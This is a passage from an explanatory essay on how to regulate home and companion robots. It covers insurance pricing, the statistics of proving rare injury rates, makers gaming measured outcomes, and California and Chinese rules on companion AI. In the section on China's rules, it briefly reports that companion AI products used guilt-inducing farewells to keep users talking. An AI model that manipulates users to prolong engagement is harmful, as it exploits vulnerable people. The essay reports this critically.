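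The $40 redesign cut expected damages from $100 per robot to $20. A maker with 10,000 robots would expect ten claims without it, so Z is about 0.1. If the rest of the industry still averages $100, the redesign lowers the maker's premium only to about $92 per robot, saving $8 for the $40 spent. The redesign pays for itself only if Z reaches one half, which takes about 270 expected claims, or 270,000 robots, far more than any maker of home humanoids has.

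The insurer could inspect the robot instead of waiting for claims. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began as this kind of inspector in the 1890s, with money from fire insurers. If the inspector found that the new design was five times safer, the insurer could charge $20 from the first day. But it would then be basing the price on the design, because the outcomes hadn't happened yet.

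### Three million hours

The insurer's difficulty comes from the statistics of rare events. Suppose a maker wants to show that its robots seriously injure people less than once in a million hours. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no injuries in T hours would be

e^(−T ÷ 1,000,000).

To be 95% confident that the injury rate is below one per million hours, the maker needs an injury-free record so long that robots with that rate would have only a 5% chance of matching it. That takes 1,000,000 × ln 20 hours, or about 3 million. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three, which says that after n hours without an injury, the true hourly rate is probably below 3 ÷ n.

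Ten thousand robots that each work four hours a day near people accumulate 3 million hours in 75 days, while one hundred robots need more than 20 years. If someone is hurt during that time, the proof takes longer.

| Serious injuries so far | Hours needed | With 10,000 robots | With 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million | 75 days | 20.5 years |
| One | 4.7 million | 119 days | 32 years |
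| Two | 6.3 million | 157 days | 43 years |

The self-driving industry has the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than American drivers do. A test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

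The figures for robots are optimistic in two ways. They assume that people are nearby for all four hours, and if people are nearby for only one, the 75 days become 300. They also assume that the robot stays the same. If the maker changes the software that controls movement every 30 days, each version runs for only 1.2 million hours, and a month without incidents shows only that the rate is probably below 2.5 per million hours.

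One serious injury per million hours isn't a very demanding standard either. At that rate, the fleet of 10,000 would seriously injure about 15 people a year.

*Beyond the CES hype* (Corso, 2026), a commentary by a robotics professor who co-founded an AI company, argues that home robots must work safely and efficiently 99.999% of the time, since a single mistake could leave a burner on. Applied to chores, that standard allows fewer than one serious mistake in 100,000. Showing that robots meet it takes 300,000 chores without a serious mistake, which 100 robots doing five chores a day each would finish in 600 days. The robots would first have to become reliable enough to pass such a test, and Figure's robots failed 44% of their household trials.

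A small fleet can still show quickly that a robot is very dangerous. If a robot seriously hurt someone once in every 10,000 hours of use, 100 of them used four hours a day would produce the first injury after 25 days on average. A regulator can therefore use outcomes to remove a very dangerous new robot, but not to confirm that a new robot is safe. Outcome measures suit large fleets that have been in use for a while. They provide little information about a product in its first year, when families know least about it.

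### Aiming at the number

Even with a large fleet, makers may try to improve the measured number without improving the robots. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, examined rules that set an outcome and let the company choose the method. Economists like such rules because a company can look for the cheapest way to comply, and may find one that no regulator would have thought of. Coglianese warned that there is little evidence on how well they work, and that companies will aim at whatever the regulator measures. Volkswagen, for example, programmed about eleven million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to control pollution properly only during the test.

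A robot maker charged for each reported injury could lower its bill by preventing injuries, for example by fitting a softer arm. It could also discourage reports by making the form hard to find in the app, or by offering families a free month of service if they don't fill it in. Discouraging reports is cheaper, and it is hard to detect because the injuries happen in private homes.

This criticism is strongest for harms that are rare or slow. Rare injuries leave too few cases to judge a maker by, and slow harms happen without a single incident that a maker could report or an insurer could pay for. For example, the autistic children who kept Qrobot became less interested in other people over eight weeks, according to their guardians. A regulator could order makers to test what happens when the robot is taken away, but so far legislators have preferred to regulate the design of companion AI.

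### Laws on artificial friends

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that hold humanlike conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition mentions no type of device, so it probably covers ElliQ and would also cover a revived Moxie. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. An Echo that sets timers is exempt, while Alexa+ is harder to classify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about what counts as "sustained".

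The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide and, from July 2027, to report how often they referred someone to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must tell the child that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

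None of this limits engagement as an objective. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement.

China went further with its measures on humanlike AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa translates them in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to work assistants, education or customer service without such interaction. Their definition, like California's, names no type of device. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun treat children's companion toys as a typical case, and 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) advise in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that one product can fall under both these measures and robot standards.

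Article 10 forbids providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. This is the closest any of these laws comes to directly regulating a maker's objective. Other articles would have affected several of the companies described earlier. A provider must stop when the user asks to leave and can't prolong the conversation, which rules out the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. Providers must also give notice before shutting down, where possible, and can't offer children a virtual relative or partner.

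The ban on addiction as a goal will be hard to enforce because a company can reward its managers for daily conversations and describe the goal as customer satisfaction. Regulators get some help from the safety assessments providers must submit, which must cover how long people use the service.

The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum, for violations that harm someone's life or health, at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, charges 169,800 yuan for the U1 Pro, a lifelike humanoid that it sells for "emotional companionship". The largest fine is little more than the price of one robot, and UBTech had taken more than 13,000 pre-orders for the U1 series by July. In serious cases, the authorities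 can also order a company to suspend the service, which would cost it far more. Companies seem to be paying attention. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that three big Chinese platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features, though the state news agency doesn't establish that the rules were the reason.

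Reminders based on continuous use suit home robots badly, because someone could depend on a robot completely without using it for two hours at a stretch. China requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and California requires one after three hours for children. ElliQ's users talk to it in short bursts that add up to about 23 minutes a day, so neither reminder would appear.

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory standard for humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, list some of its planned requirements. Robots would have to keep reminding people that they are robots, limit "excessive" emotional companionship, and have a single control that turns off their emotional mode. They would also have to automatically protect private moments from being recorded, and carry an unalterable identity code to help investigators trace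 them after an accident. The ministry proposed eight other standards at the same time, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety.

The ministry also wants basic companionship to remain available without payment, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026). That could stop a maker from raising the fee once a child has grown attached, but it could also leave the maker with no income to run the servers. Moxie's owners lost their robots in roughly this way.

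| Rule | Does it cover home robots? | Is it in force? | Does it limit engagement-seeking design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Probably, if the robot can sustain a relationship | Yes, since January 2026 | Barely; break reminders for known children |
| China's measures on humanlike AI | Probably, if it offers continuing emotional interaction | Yes, since July 2026 | Yes; addiction can't be a goal of the service |
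| China's planned humanoid standard | Yes, but only humanoids | No; comments close on 9 December 2026 | It would ban inducing emotional dependence |

The last of these might miss the robots with the strongest evidence of attachment. ElliQ looks like a lamp, and Qrobot is a penguin.

### Telling makers what to build

The main advantage of design requirements, such as an emotional off switch, over outcome measures is that a regulator can check them by inspecting one robot. A safety rule for refrigerators had the same advantage. In the 1950s, American children were suffocating inside discarded refrigerators whose latches opened only from the outside. A law passed in 1956 led to a rule that a child must be able to push the door open from inside with no more than 15 pounds of force. Any laboratory could test a new model in a minute, before a family bought it, without waiting for 3 million hours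 of use.

Such a rule is harder to write for a robot. If a standard capped NEO's grip at 40 newtons to protect children's wrists, each arm could hold only about 9 pounds, half its present limit, which might rule out a full pot. An outcome rule would let the maker keep the strong grip and ensure that the robot uses it only on pots. That robot could be better, but its software might mistake a wrist for a pot handle.

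Prescribed standards also become outdated quickly, because a robot can receive new software every month, whereas a refrigerator door works the same way for twenty years. Standards for two-legged robots are still unfinished. A robot that passes a test in a laboratory kitchen may behave differently in a real one, and a maker that knows the test can prepare for it, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests.

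The two approaches can work in sequence. A new robot would have to meet design standards before it went on sale, and the regulator would then let the fleet grow only as the injury record improved. Corso's advice to solve one household task at a time, as carmakers did with cruise control and lane following, would suit this scheme because a robot that does only one job is easier to test. At four hours a day near people, 75 days without a serious injury would support the following claims.

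| Robots in homes | Hours in 75 days | What a clean record shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | Less than one serious injury in 10,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | Less than one in 100,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 million | Less than one in a million hours |

If the robots were just bad enough to fail, they would injure about three people in each stage before the regulator stopped it, whereas a fleet of 10,000 would injure 300 in 75 days at the worst of these rates. The maker would lose five months of sales, which a start-up might not survive. The count would also have to restart after any update that changed how the robot moved, so a maker close to the end of its 75 days would have a reason to delay an update, even one that fixed a hazard.
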